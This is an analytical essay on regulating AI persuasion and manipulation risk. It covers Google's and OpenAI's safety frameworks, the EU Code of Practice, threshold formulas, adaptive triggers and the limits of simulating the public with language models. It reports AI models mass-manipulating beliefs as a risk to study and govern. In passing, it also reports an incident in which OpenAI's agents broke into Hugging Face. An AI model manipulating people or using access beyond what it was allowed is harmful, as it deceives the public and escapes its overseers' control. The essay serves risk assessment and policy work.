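A study like this could show which safeguards hold up best, but a developer would still need to know how persuasive a model can be before it requires them. Google and OpenAI both address harmful manipulation in their public safety frameworks, but neither has set a numerical threshold for it.

### What the companies have committed to

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google would treat manipulation as a potentially severe risk. Under version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and this would reasonably result in severe harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

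The definition combines an ability with a consequence. A laboratory can test how much a model changes beliefs, but whether severe harm follows depends on how many people the model reaches. Google therefore has to assume, explicitly or implicitly, how many people that will be before deciding whether a model has reached the threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the research organization GovAI, finds that Google could justify its levels better and doesn't say who can block a release.

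OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety framework in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on rules for its models' behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need societal solutions and that they don't fit its definition of severe harm. thezvi quotes and rejects these reasons in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replying that harm which is reversible today may not stay reversible. An anonymous safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the change seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Another expert called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming.

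Manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with EU and Californian law. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons and for loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation. It does not yet estimate how likely or severe this risk is, and it expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it. The severe harms it lists include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but mass manipulation could do great damage without causing such an incident.

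AiNews reports that when Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, the company said it had struggled to determine when its models crossed the thresholds it had already defined. It would probably be even harder to determine when a model crosses a threshold for manipulation, because the effects of manipulation vary so much by topic and country.

### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The Code's text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that every signatory must assess. This risk covers strategically distorting the behavior or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. Meta declined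 to sign the Code, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro, but the Act still applies to it.

For each of the four risks, a signatory has to:

1. Write scenarios in which the harm could occur.
2. Evaluate the model, for which simulation is one of the accepted methods.
3. Model the pathways from the AI model to the harm.
4. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
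5. Define measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached.
6. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around.
7. State the foreseeable conditions in which that decision would no longer be justified, and revise the report to the EU's AI Office if one of them occurs.

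A signatory may replace the tiers in step 5 with different criteria if tiers are unsuitable for a risk, except when that risk is manipulation. OpenAI's published framework therefore seems not to meet the requirement for tiers, although it is only a summary of what the company gives the AI Office, and the full version may include them.

Scenario discovery would be a natural way to carry out step 7. The box it found for refusals, with minimum values for reach, effect and displacement, already lists conditions in which a safeguard stops being adequate. But a company doesn't have to use scenario discovery, because a few words of qualitative judgment can satisfy step 4.

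Companies also choose their own acceptable level of risk. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, considers the requirement to choose it in advance the main protection, because this stops a company from relaxing its standard just before a launch. It also reports that almost no company in the industry had defined an acceptable level of risk when the Code came out.

In a taskforce, the signatories and the Commission have since discussed some of the gaps. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that at the third meeting they considered how to write realistic manipulation scenarios for chatbots, third-party apps and AI agents. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that on July 17 the AI Office showed how data on the use of a released model can feed into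 risk assessment. The AI Office also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go further because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe, and insisted that they were only for exceptional circumstances.

### From a limit on harm to a limit on persuasiveness

The worked example can turn a limit on harm into a limit on capability. There, the shift in opinion is reach × effect × multiplier, where the multiplier is the fraction of influence that safeguards leave in place. If the shift must not exceed 1 percentage point, then

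largest acceptable effect = 1 ÷ (reach × multiplier)

The table gives the result in percentage points of opinion change per conversation. "No limit" means the formula gives more than 100 points, which no conversation could achieve.

| Safeguard | Displacement | 5% reach | 20% reach | 40% reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Refusals | 90% | 22 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Refusals | 10% | No limit | 26.3 | 13.2 |
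| Public defence | Any | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Both | 90% | 44 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Both | 10% | No limit | 52.6 | 26.3 |

Suppose a regulator fixed the threshold at 5 points. Without safeguards, a model at the threshold would shift opinion by 0.25 points at a reach of 5%, so the regulator would require extra precautions at a quarter of the permitted harm. At a reach of 40%, the same model would shift opinion by 2 points, twice the limit, and still be allowed without them. A fixed threshold is therefore too strict when reach is low and too lax when it is high. A threshold that varies with reach avoids this problem, and the Code seems to allow one, since tiers may include other metrics alongside capability.

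The measured effect also depends on how the model is tested. In Kalla's experiment, one open conversation changed opinion by 21 points, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion changed it by 1. The higher figure exceeds 10 of the 18 entries in the table, and the lower one exceeds none. A threshold in points therefore means little unless the regulator also specifies the test, including the topic, the instructions to the model and the kind of conversation.

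The two rows for refusals show how much their benefit depends on other companies. At 40% reach, refusals raise the acceptable effect from 2.5 points to only 2.7 if nearly all blocked manipulators can go elsewhere, but to 13.2 if few can. Google's practice of counting a release as less risky when poorly guarded rivals are already public is sound for a single release, but fails if every developer reasons the same way. With an effect of 7 points and a reach of 40%, the shift is 2.8 points without safeguards. One company's refusals would reduce it by only 0.25 points at 90% displacement, so each company could correctly conclude that its own refusals hardly matter. If they all refused and displacement fell to 10%, the shift would drop to 0.53 points, well within the limit. Google notes that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

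A regulator that doesn't know reach or displacement might look for a threshold that holds in every world it considers. With both safeguards in place, that threshold is 5.5 points. If the regulator disregards the worst of the nine combinations of reach and displacement, the threshold rises by about two-thirds, to 9.1. The choice of how many bad worlds to tolerate also affected the comparison of safeguards. A safety margin would lower the limit further. If tests might capture only half of what a skilled manipulator could get out of a model, a limit of 5.5 points in the world means a limit of about 2.7 in the laboratory.

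### Pathways instead of a single line

Planners who can't forecast a quantity can often still measure it as it changes. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways is a method that uses this idea, and Dutch flood planning is the standard example. The planner works out the conditions, rather than the date, at which each measure will stop being good enough. A dike might suffice until the sea has risen by half a meter, whether that takes thirty years or eighty. The planner then picks something to monitor (a signpost), sets the value at which work on the next measure must begin (a trigger), and prepares that measure in advance.

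Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments revisit their AI preparations whenever conditions cross signposts agreed beforehand. They also note that some AI developers have adopted "if-then commitments", in which a dangerous capability triggers a specific safeguard. Developers can make these commitments without predicting when the capability will arrive. For persuasion, the trigger would need to include a system's reach as well as its capability.

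In the worked example, with an effect of 7 points, each policy is good enough up to a certain reach:

| Policy | Reach at which the shift hits 1 point |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 14% |
| Refusals by one company, 90% displacement | 16% |
| Public defence | 29% |
| Public defence and one company's refusals, 90% displacement | 31% |
| Public defence and refusals by all companies, 10% displacement | Never |

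This suggests that public defence should be working before reach gets to 14%, and that a rule binding all developers should come next, because refusals by one company would only raise the limit from 29% to 31%.

The trigger must be set below the limit by the amount reach will grow while the regulator prepares. If an industry-wide rule takes nine months to put in place and reach grows by 1 percentage point a month, work on the rule must begin when reach is about 20%. At 2 points a month, work must begin at about 11%, before the first safeguard is needed. A regulator facing fast growth would have to draft the rule now and keep it ready.

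A workable signpost would be a monthly survey that asks a random sample of adults whether they have discussed politics with a chatbot in the past month. The 2026 Pew survey provides a rough first reading, with 8% of American adults having used a chatbot for information about the election. Such a survey would overstate manipulation, since most of these conversations are presumably honest, and it would miss people who mistook a bot for a human. Usage data from developers, like those the AI Office discussed in July, could help with the first problem but not the second.

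The regulator should track the effect of a conversation as well as reach, because if that effect rose from 7 points to 21, public defence would fail at a reach of 9.5% instead of 29%. It can do this by repeating a standard persuasion test on the most persuasive models available to the public, including those without safeguards. It could get some idea of displacement by sending the same manipulative requests to many models and counting how many comply.

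### Triggers that fire too late or too often

Sampling error in surveys causes false alarms. Suppose true reach stays at 18%, the trigger is 20%, and each monthly survey covers 1,000 people. About one survey in twenty will show more than 20% by chance, so over a year the regulator has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting for two high readings in a row cuts that to about 3% but adds a month's delay. Surveying 4,000 people nearly eliminates false alarms without the delay but costs more.

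False alarms matter because safeguards have downsides. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Safeguards against persuasion would also lead a model to refuse some useful conversations. After imposing safeguards in response to two false alarms, a regulator might hesitate to do so a third time.

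Late triggers are probably the greater danger with elections. A campaign could switch on its chatbots three weeks before the vote, and a monthly survey might not report the rise until after the result. Surveying weekly and lowering the trigger as an election approaches would help, but some safeguards would still take too long. A platform can show prepared warnings within days, whereas training the public takes months.

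OpenAI's experience with hacking risk illustrates how a trigger can work in practice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August 19 the company had paused its largest planned run of one type of training while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI did not conclude that the model met the threshold until September 1, in *Path to Astra*, so acting on the possibility gained it more than three weeks. But even this cautious trigger came after the first serious incident, in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

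The "cannot rule out" rule would not transfer well to persuasion. Experiments have recorded opinion changes much larger than 2.5 points, so nobody can rule out that a leading model changes opinion by more than that in a conversation. A trigger set at the strictest figure in the threshold table would already have fired and would fire again for every new model, so companies would soon treat it as a formality.

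People can also disagree about whether a trigger has been met. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations, and that nobody can yet reliably verify whether a model has crossed its developer's published threshold. It would help to choose the survey questions, the sample size and the organization that runs the survey before anyone knows the results.

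Simulation can help choose the trigger. Analysts can treat the trigger value and the survey interval as levers, add survey error and implementation delays to the uncertainties, and run each version of the adaptive policy in every world. They could then count how often each trigger fires needlessly and how often too late. This seems a better use of the model than trying to find one safe level of persuasiveness.

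### Should a simulation set the limit at all?

One could argue that thresholds from simulation are premature because the inputs are uncertain. The 5.5-point figure for both safeguards depends on a guess that public defence halves influence and on a displacement rate that nobody has measured. Google calls research on severe manipulation nascent, and OpenAI doubts that tests before release are the right tool. Once the number was in a regulation, most readers would forget the guesses behind it, and a company whose model scored 5.4 could advertise it as safe.

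This is a good argument against putting a single number in law, but a much weaker one for leaving the matter to judgment, because that judgment rests on guesses about the same quantities. Suppose a company releases a model with an effect of 10 points, relies on refusals alone, and considers a shift of up to 1 point acceptable. If displacement is 90%, the company is in effect assuming that reach will stay below 11%. It may never have thought about this, but the formula makes the assumption explicit, so outsiders can compare it with surveys, which they can't do with a statement that the risk is "acceptable".

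There is also a case for using simulation only to rank safeguards and leaving the limit to politics. Lowering the permitted shift from one point to half a point would halve every acceptable effect, and no simulation can show which limit is right. Rankings depend less on the limit. For any given reach and displacement, the safeguard that leaves the smallest fraction of influence is best under any limit. Across many worlds, though, the limit can change the ranking, as it did when refusals and public defence changed places in the count of failures.

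A developer needs a threshold for applying the safeguards as well as a ranking. The politicians who choose the limit can state it in terms that voters understand, such as the maximum number of people whose votes manipulation may change in an election. Researchers can then translate that limit into a formula for the threshold, with published ranges for reach and displacement. Signatories of the Code must already update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed, and the regulator could recalculate the threshold on the same schedule.

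For now, the evidence is good enough for such a formula to trigger a closer review, but not to clear a model for release. A mistaken review wastes some staff time, while a mistaken clearance could affect an election. Even whether to trigger a review is unclear today. If manipulators had slanted every election answer that the 8% of American adults in the Pew survey received, and each answer had the full 21-point effect, the shift would be 1.7 points, above the limit. If only the 0.2% who stayed in long text conversations with a campaign's AI count, the shift would be 0.04 points, below the limit. This gap comes entirely from not knowing how many people manipulative chatbots reach, so a better persuasion test would do little to close it.

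## Do many simulated worlds make up for the lack of a validated model?

The failure counts and the threshold formula both come from one equation, shift = reach × effect × multiplier, and nobody has checked it against a real case of mass manipulation. Running it in 27 worlds, or in 27 million, changes only the inputs. If the equation is wrong, more runs produce more wrong answers. If it omits something important, every run omits it too, so the simulations can't show a safeguard failing because of it.

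One thing it omits is that people who change their minds talk to other people. Suppose each person whom a chatbot persuades goes on to persuade 0.5 others on average, each of those persuades another 0.5, and so on. For every person the chatbot persuades directly, the total is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2

A safeguard meets the 1-point limit in a world where it leaves a shift of 0.6 points, but fails if that shift doubles to 1.2 points. If each person persuaded 0.9 others, that 0.6-point shift would become ten times as large. If each person persuaded 1 or more, the belief would keep spreading until no one was left to persuade.

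The table counts the failures again with spread set to 0.5. The last column adds another guess, that the training in public defence also makes people half as likely to believe a friend who repeats the claim.

| Policy | Failures without spread, of 27 | With spread | With spread, if training also works on friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Public defence | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Refusals | 8 | 13 | 13 |
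| Both | 5 | 8 | 7 |

When spread is included, public defence fails as often as doing nothing, although it still halves the shift. If training works on friends too, public defence fails less often than refusals, which failed least often in the original count. Running the original equation, however many times, would not show that the choice might depend on whether training works on friends.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews attempts to add missing mechanisms to DICE, the standard climate economics model, which omits panic and surprise. One team added five climate tipping points that can trigger one another, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The model's estimate of the harm from an extra unit of carbon emissions rose nearly eightfold. A separate study added only the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and found it made little difference,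 so testing omissions one at a time can also mislead.

Even a very large ensemble can have this problem. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used a language model to simulate a panel of five experts, who chose the factors that will shape Germany's energy transition. The panel agreed on 15 factors with three possible states each, which allows about 14 million combinations. Random shocks then changed how strongly the factors affected one another, but no shock could add a sixteenth factor. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their method doesn't represent a break in which the system stops behaving as it used to.

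Omissions from a model are seldom random. Bankes warns that modelers describe in detail whatever they can model well and ignore what they can't, which biases the results. For AI influence, experiments measure the effects of single conversations well but hardly measure how influence spreads. A modeler who relies on these data will therefore tend to overrate safeguards that act on conversations.

### What a run can still establish

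Bankes concedes most of this. If a model hasn't been validated by experiment, Bankes writes, nobody can safely draw conclusions from it without examining alternatives. But a run can still show that "if we assume X, then Y follows computationally." Suppose a developer argues that because its model refuses 90% of manipulators, it prevents most of the harm. A single run with a displacement of 90% refutes that inference, because 91% of the influence remains. The developer can reply that displacement is lower, but then has to produce evidence for that.

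*Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* similarly argues that an analyst can use a poorly validated model to reason correctly from premises to conclusions, but only in a few legitimate ways, because the model's relation to reality is doubtful.

The objection weakens the successes more than the failures. Refusals fail in eight worlds of the original example, and all eight remain failures however much spread the analyst adds, because spread can only increase the shift. Five of the 19 successes become failures at a spread of 0.5. Still, a failure in the model doesn't prove that refusals would fail in practice. If half of every opinion change fades before the election, the fading cancels the doubling from spread, and stronger fading would remove some of the original failures. A regulator who finds a failure should therefore ask whether anything outside the model would prevent it.

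Finding no failures is much weaker evidence. It is convincing only if everything the model omits would make the safeguard look better, and an analyst can rarely know that. The evidence is somewhat stronger if people who doubted the safeguard chose the worlds and the rival models.

RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) concludes that researchers should validate their research strategy instead of the model. They have to justify which models they included, how they sampled from them, and how they drew conclusions from the runs. This standard is sensible, but the choice of worlds must then provide much of the support for those conclusions that experimental tests provide elsewhere.

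### Ranges that decide the answer

Suppose an analyst caps reach at 8%, the figure from the Pew survey. Even with an effect of 21 points, public defence leaves a shift of 0.84 points, so it never fails. With a cap of 10%, the remaining shift is 1.05 points and public defence fails. The analyst's choice of cap therefore determines whether public defence is perfectly robust before any simulation is run. If the range instead allows manipulators to reach every adult, both safeguards together leave 2 points at an effect of 21, even when displacement is only 10%, so every policy fails somewhere.

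It helps to report the point at which a policy stops being enough, as adaptive pathways do, instead of a verdict on the policy. With an effect of 21 points, public defence is enough up to a reach of 9.5%, and that limit is the same whether the analyst tests reaches up to 10% or up to 100%.

Analysts often call an ensemble "scenario neutral" if it covers the ranges evenly and gives no scenario a special likelihood. Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, tested whether such neutrality is possible. They modeled the Upper Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of farms, towns and other users hold rights to a limited supply of water. They compared four ways of choosing the worlds:

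- an even spread centered on recent history
- scenarios based on climate projections
- scenarios based on reconstructions of the distant past
- an even spread wide enough to cover all of the others.

The most important factors and the most secure users differed among the four sets of worlds. Eos, a science news magazine, reports that the choice of factors to monitor could also vary starkly. A water authority could therefore spend years monitoring the wrong factors because of the sampling method.

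Counting worlds involves hidden assumptions about which values occur together, as well as hidden probabilities. If manipulators who reach more people affect each of them less, the same three values of reach and effect pair up as 5% with 21 points, 20% with 7 points and 40% with 1 point, and public defence never fails. If reach and effect rise together instead, it fails in a third of the worlds. Sampling all nine pairs evenly treats the two quantities as unrelated, which is also an assumption about the world.

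Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, concludes that no way of exploring is strictly neutral and that analysts should vary the design of the experiment as well as its inputs. For persuasion, one design might start from the 2026 elections, another from the growth of chatbot use, and a third from how earlier media changed politics. If public defence did better than refusals in all three, that would be stronger evidence than a lead in one design with three times as many runs.

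### Language models as simulated citizens

Language-model agents might supply some of the missing mechanisms. In the most relevant trial so far, five emergency planners at an American university used a system called *WhatIf* to rehearse evacuations. It simulated 12,278 people at an outdoor graduation ceremony. A language model generated each person's intended destination and the reason for it, while ordinary software moved the crowd. The planners could change exits, announcements and police positions during a run, question individual agents, and return to an earlier moment to try something else.

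In one scenario, a gunman attacked the ceremony. A planner noticed agents with disabilities crossing the whole stadium under fire to reach the only exit with a ramp. The team had not raised this problem in its earlier discussion exercises. The discovery was useful even if the agents didn't behave like real people, because anyone can confirm the ramp's position on a map.

The crowd was less convincing. Agents gathered in orderly groups under gunfire, and when the planner questioned them, it turned out they were trying to reach agreement before they moved. Another planner thought the agents' answers were too alike. Newer systems might do better, because this one used GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now old model, and gave each agent limited information to keep the simulation fast. All the planners came from one team, three of them had helped with the design, and no other group worked through the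 same scenarios without the system. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the planners would have found the ramp problem without it.

Stronger models still simulate the public poorly. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the profiles of 640 invented Koreans and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. The simulated answers differed from the real ones by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons of which of two groups favored a policy more, GPT-6-sol's answers matched the real surveys in 49 and showed the opposite in 51. Adding a full life story to each person's age, sex, education and region did not improve the results.

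The simulated people were also too similar to one another. When Jang and colleagues used the original questionnaires, two GPT-6-sol agents with the same demographic profile chose the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. This would badly distort a model of persuasion, because similar agents tend to accept or reject a message together. The simulation could show nearly everyone persuaded, or almost no one, where a real population would divide.

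Jang and colleagues then had the agents debate in groups of six. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol agents changed sides over three rounds. But in five of the six models, the groups reached nearly the same final positions when each agent saw only its own earlier remarks as they did when the agents debated. An analyst using these agents to estimate spread would therefore count changes of mind that other agents didn't cause as social influence.

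The last test compared agents with a real event, a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens that considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panelists who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day meeting. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and with all six models, a majority ended up in favor of stopping. The comparison is a little unfair because the agents had no expert sessions or moderators and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, but these differences alone probably don't explain errors this large.

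Adding more simulated people doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (September 2026) reports that, when equally large samples of real and simulated people were compared at increasing sizes, the error approached zero for the real people but leveled off well above zero for the simulated ones. On one immigration question, 36% of real people chose the neutral answer, compared with 22% of simulated people. Adding more simulated worlds has the same limit, because extra runs reduce chance variation but not systematic error.

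Simulated experiments have given more favorable results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with 156 published studies, in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. However, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, a team that used it to test 100 safeguards that work and 100 that don't would approve 81 of the first group and 83 of the second, so the test would be useless for choosing safeguards. Language models also tend to exaggerate the size of effects.

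Simulations of particular individuals do well on familiar questions but poorly on new material, which by definition includes any new kind of AI manipulation. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), one set of "digital twins" predicted people's answers 87.7% as accurately as those people repeated them. On new material, the correlation between twins and people was about 0.20, which explains 4% of the variation.

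The developers of these systems often acknowledge similar limits. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that language models reproduced several patterns in how people update their beliefs, but concluded that researchers still need human data to estimate effect sizes. *SocioVerse2* (2026) treats the difference between two branches of its simulation as a fact about the simulation alone until outside evidence confirms it.

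### Rival models and real data

The most direct remedy for doubt about a model's structure is to run several structures. Reddel's thesis did this with three belief rules, and the policies' expected benefit depended on the rule. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, combined published accounts of the economy, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming into 100 different models. They found the best emissions policy for each model, tested all 100 policies in all 100 models, and chose the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

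That policy reaches zero carbon emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that does best when all the models count equally. The dates differ because emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon more than the ideal amount causes on average four times as much regret as emitting that much less, and up to fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets come from models in which warming slows economic growth permanently. Without those models, Rennels and colleagues would probably have recommended slower cuts. All 100 models come from the published literature, so they all omit any mechanism that no climate economist has written about.

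Rival structures can still settle a choice that one structure leaves open. The three columns of the spread table are three structures, and the count of failures favors refusals in two of them and public defence in the third. Greatest regret favors public defence in all three:

| Structure | Greatest regret of refusals | Greatest regret of public defence |
|---|---|---|
| No spread | 3.4 points | 2.6 points |
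| Spread | 6.9 points | 5.2 points |
| Spread, and training also works on friends | 9.7 points | 2.4 points |

So if beliefs spread in one of these three ways, a regulator who cares about the size of the shift could choose public defence without knowing which one is correct.

An ensemble of rival model structures is more useful if researchers first remove the ones that contradict the evidence. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, show how to test a belief rule at two levels, the individual and the population. In their model, people exchange arguments and more readily accept those that fit their existing views. They had measured the strength of this bias in an experiment where people read arguments about six ways of generating electricity. They then simulated a whole population, and the bias strength that best reproduced the spread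 of opinions in the survey was compatible with the experimental estimate.

This agreement is stronger evidence than a good fit at either level alone, because a rule can describe individuals well and still produce an unrealistic society. But the model matched the society-level opinions only after Banisch and Shamon added a source of random, balanced arguments from outside the group, and they could adjust its strength. The survey also shows opinions at only one time, so two rules could reproduce it equally well and still give different predictions about what a safeguard would do. Banisch and Shamon describe earlier research in which competing rules gave opposite predictions about how personalized feeds affect polarization.

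For AI influence, a model should reproduce results from both the laboratory and the field before anyone uses it to compare safeguards. The worked example can't be tested this way, because reach and effect are inputs and it will match any figures the analyst enters. To test a model, an analyst would fit it to some results and check whether it predicts others.

Existing data can rule out the common assumption that opinion changes fade at a constant rate. In one large experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, less than 0.02% would remain after ten months, but the AI Security Institute's team found in its experiment that about 15% did. The two experiments differed in topic and method, but not nearly enough to explain a gap that large. A model needs at least two kinds of opinion change, one that fades quickly and one that lasts.

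The model should also explain why one open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth, and why so few voters reply to a campaign's AI. A model fitted only to paid participants would probably fail to predict the low reply rate. Agents based on language models need a further test, like the one in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which gives a model arguments that real people have read and compares how its answers shift with how theirs did.

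When simulated people are wrong by a consistent amount, researchers can correct for the error. Hullman and colleagues recommend combining a small human sample with a large simulated one. In a made-up example, a warning reduces persuasion by 60% among 10,000 simulated people. Researchers also test the warning on 500 real people and find a 45% reduction, but the language model predicted 58% for those same people. They subtract the 13-point error from 60% to get a corrected estimate of 47%. This method requires a test on real people. It doesn't work for the spread of a belief through a country, because nobody can run even a small version of that on a random sample of strangers.

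Passing all these tests would not show that a model is right about a future in which manipulative chatbots reach 40% of adults, since nobody has observed such a future. Most of the field results also concern campaigns, so a model could pass and still be wrong about AI companions and advisers. If the team kept only the worlds that resemble 2026, that choice would also fix the result in advance. The team should use the tests to remove belief rules that contradict the experiments, but keep the range for future reach wide.
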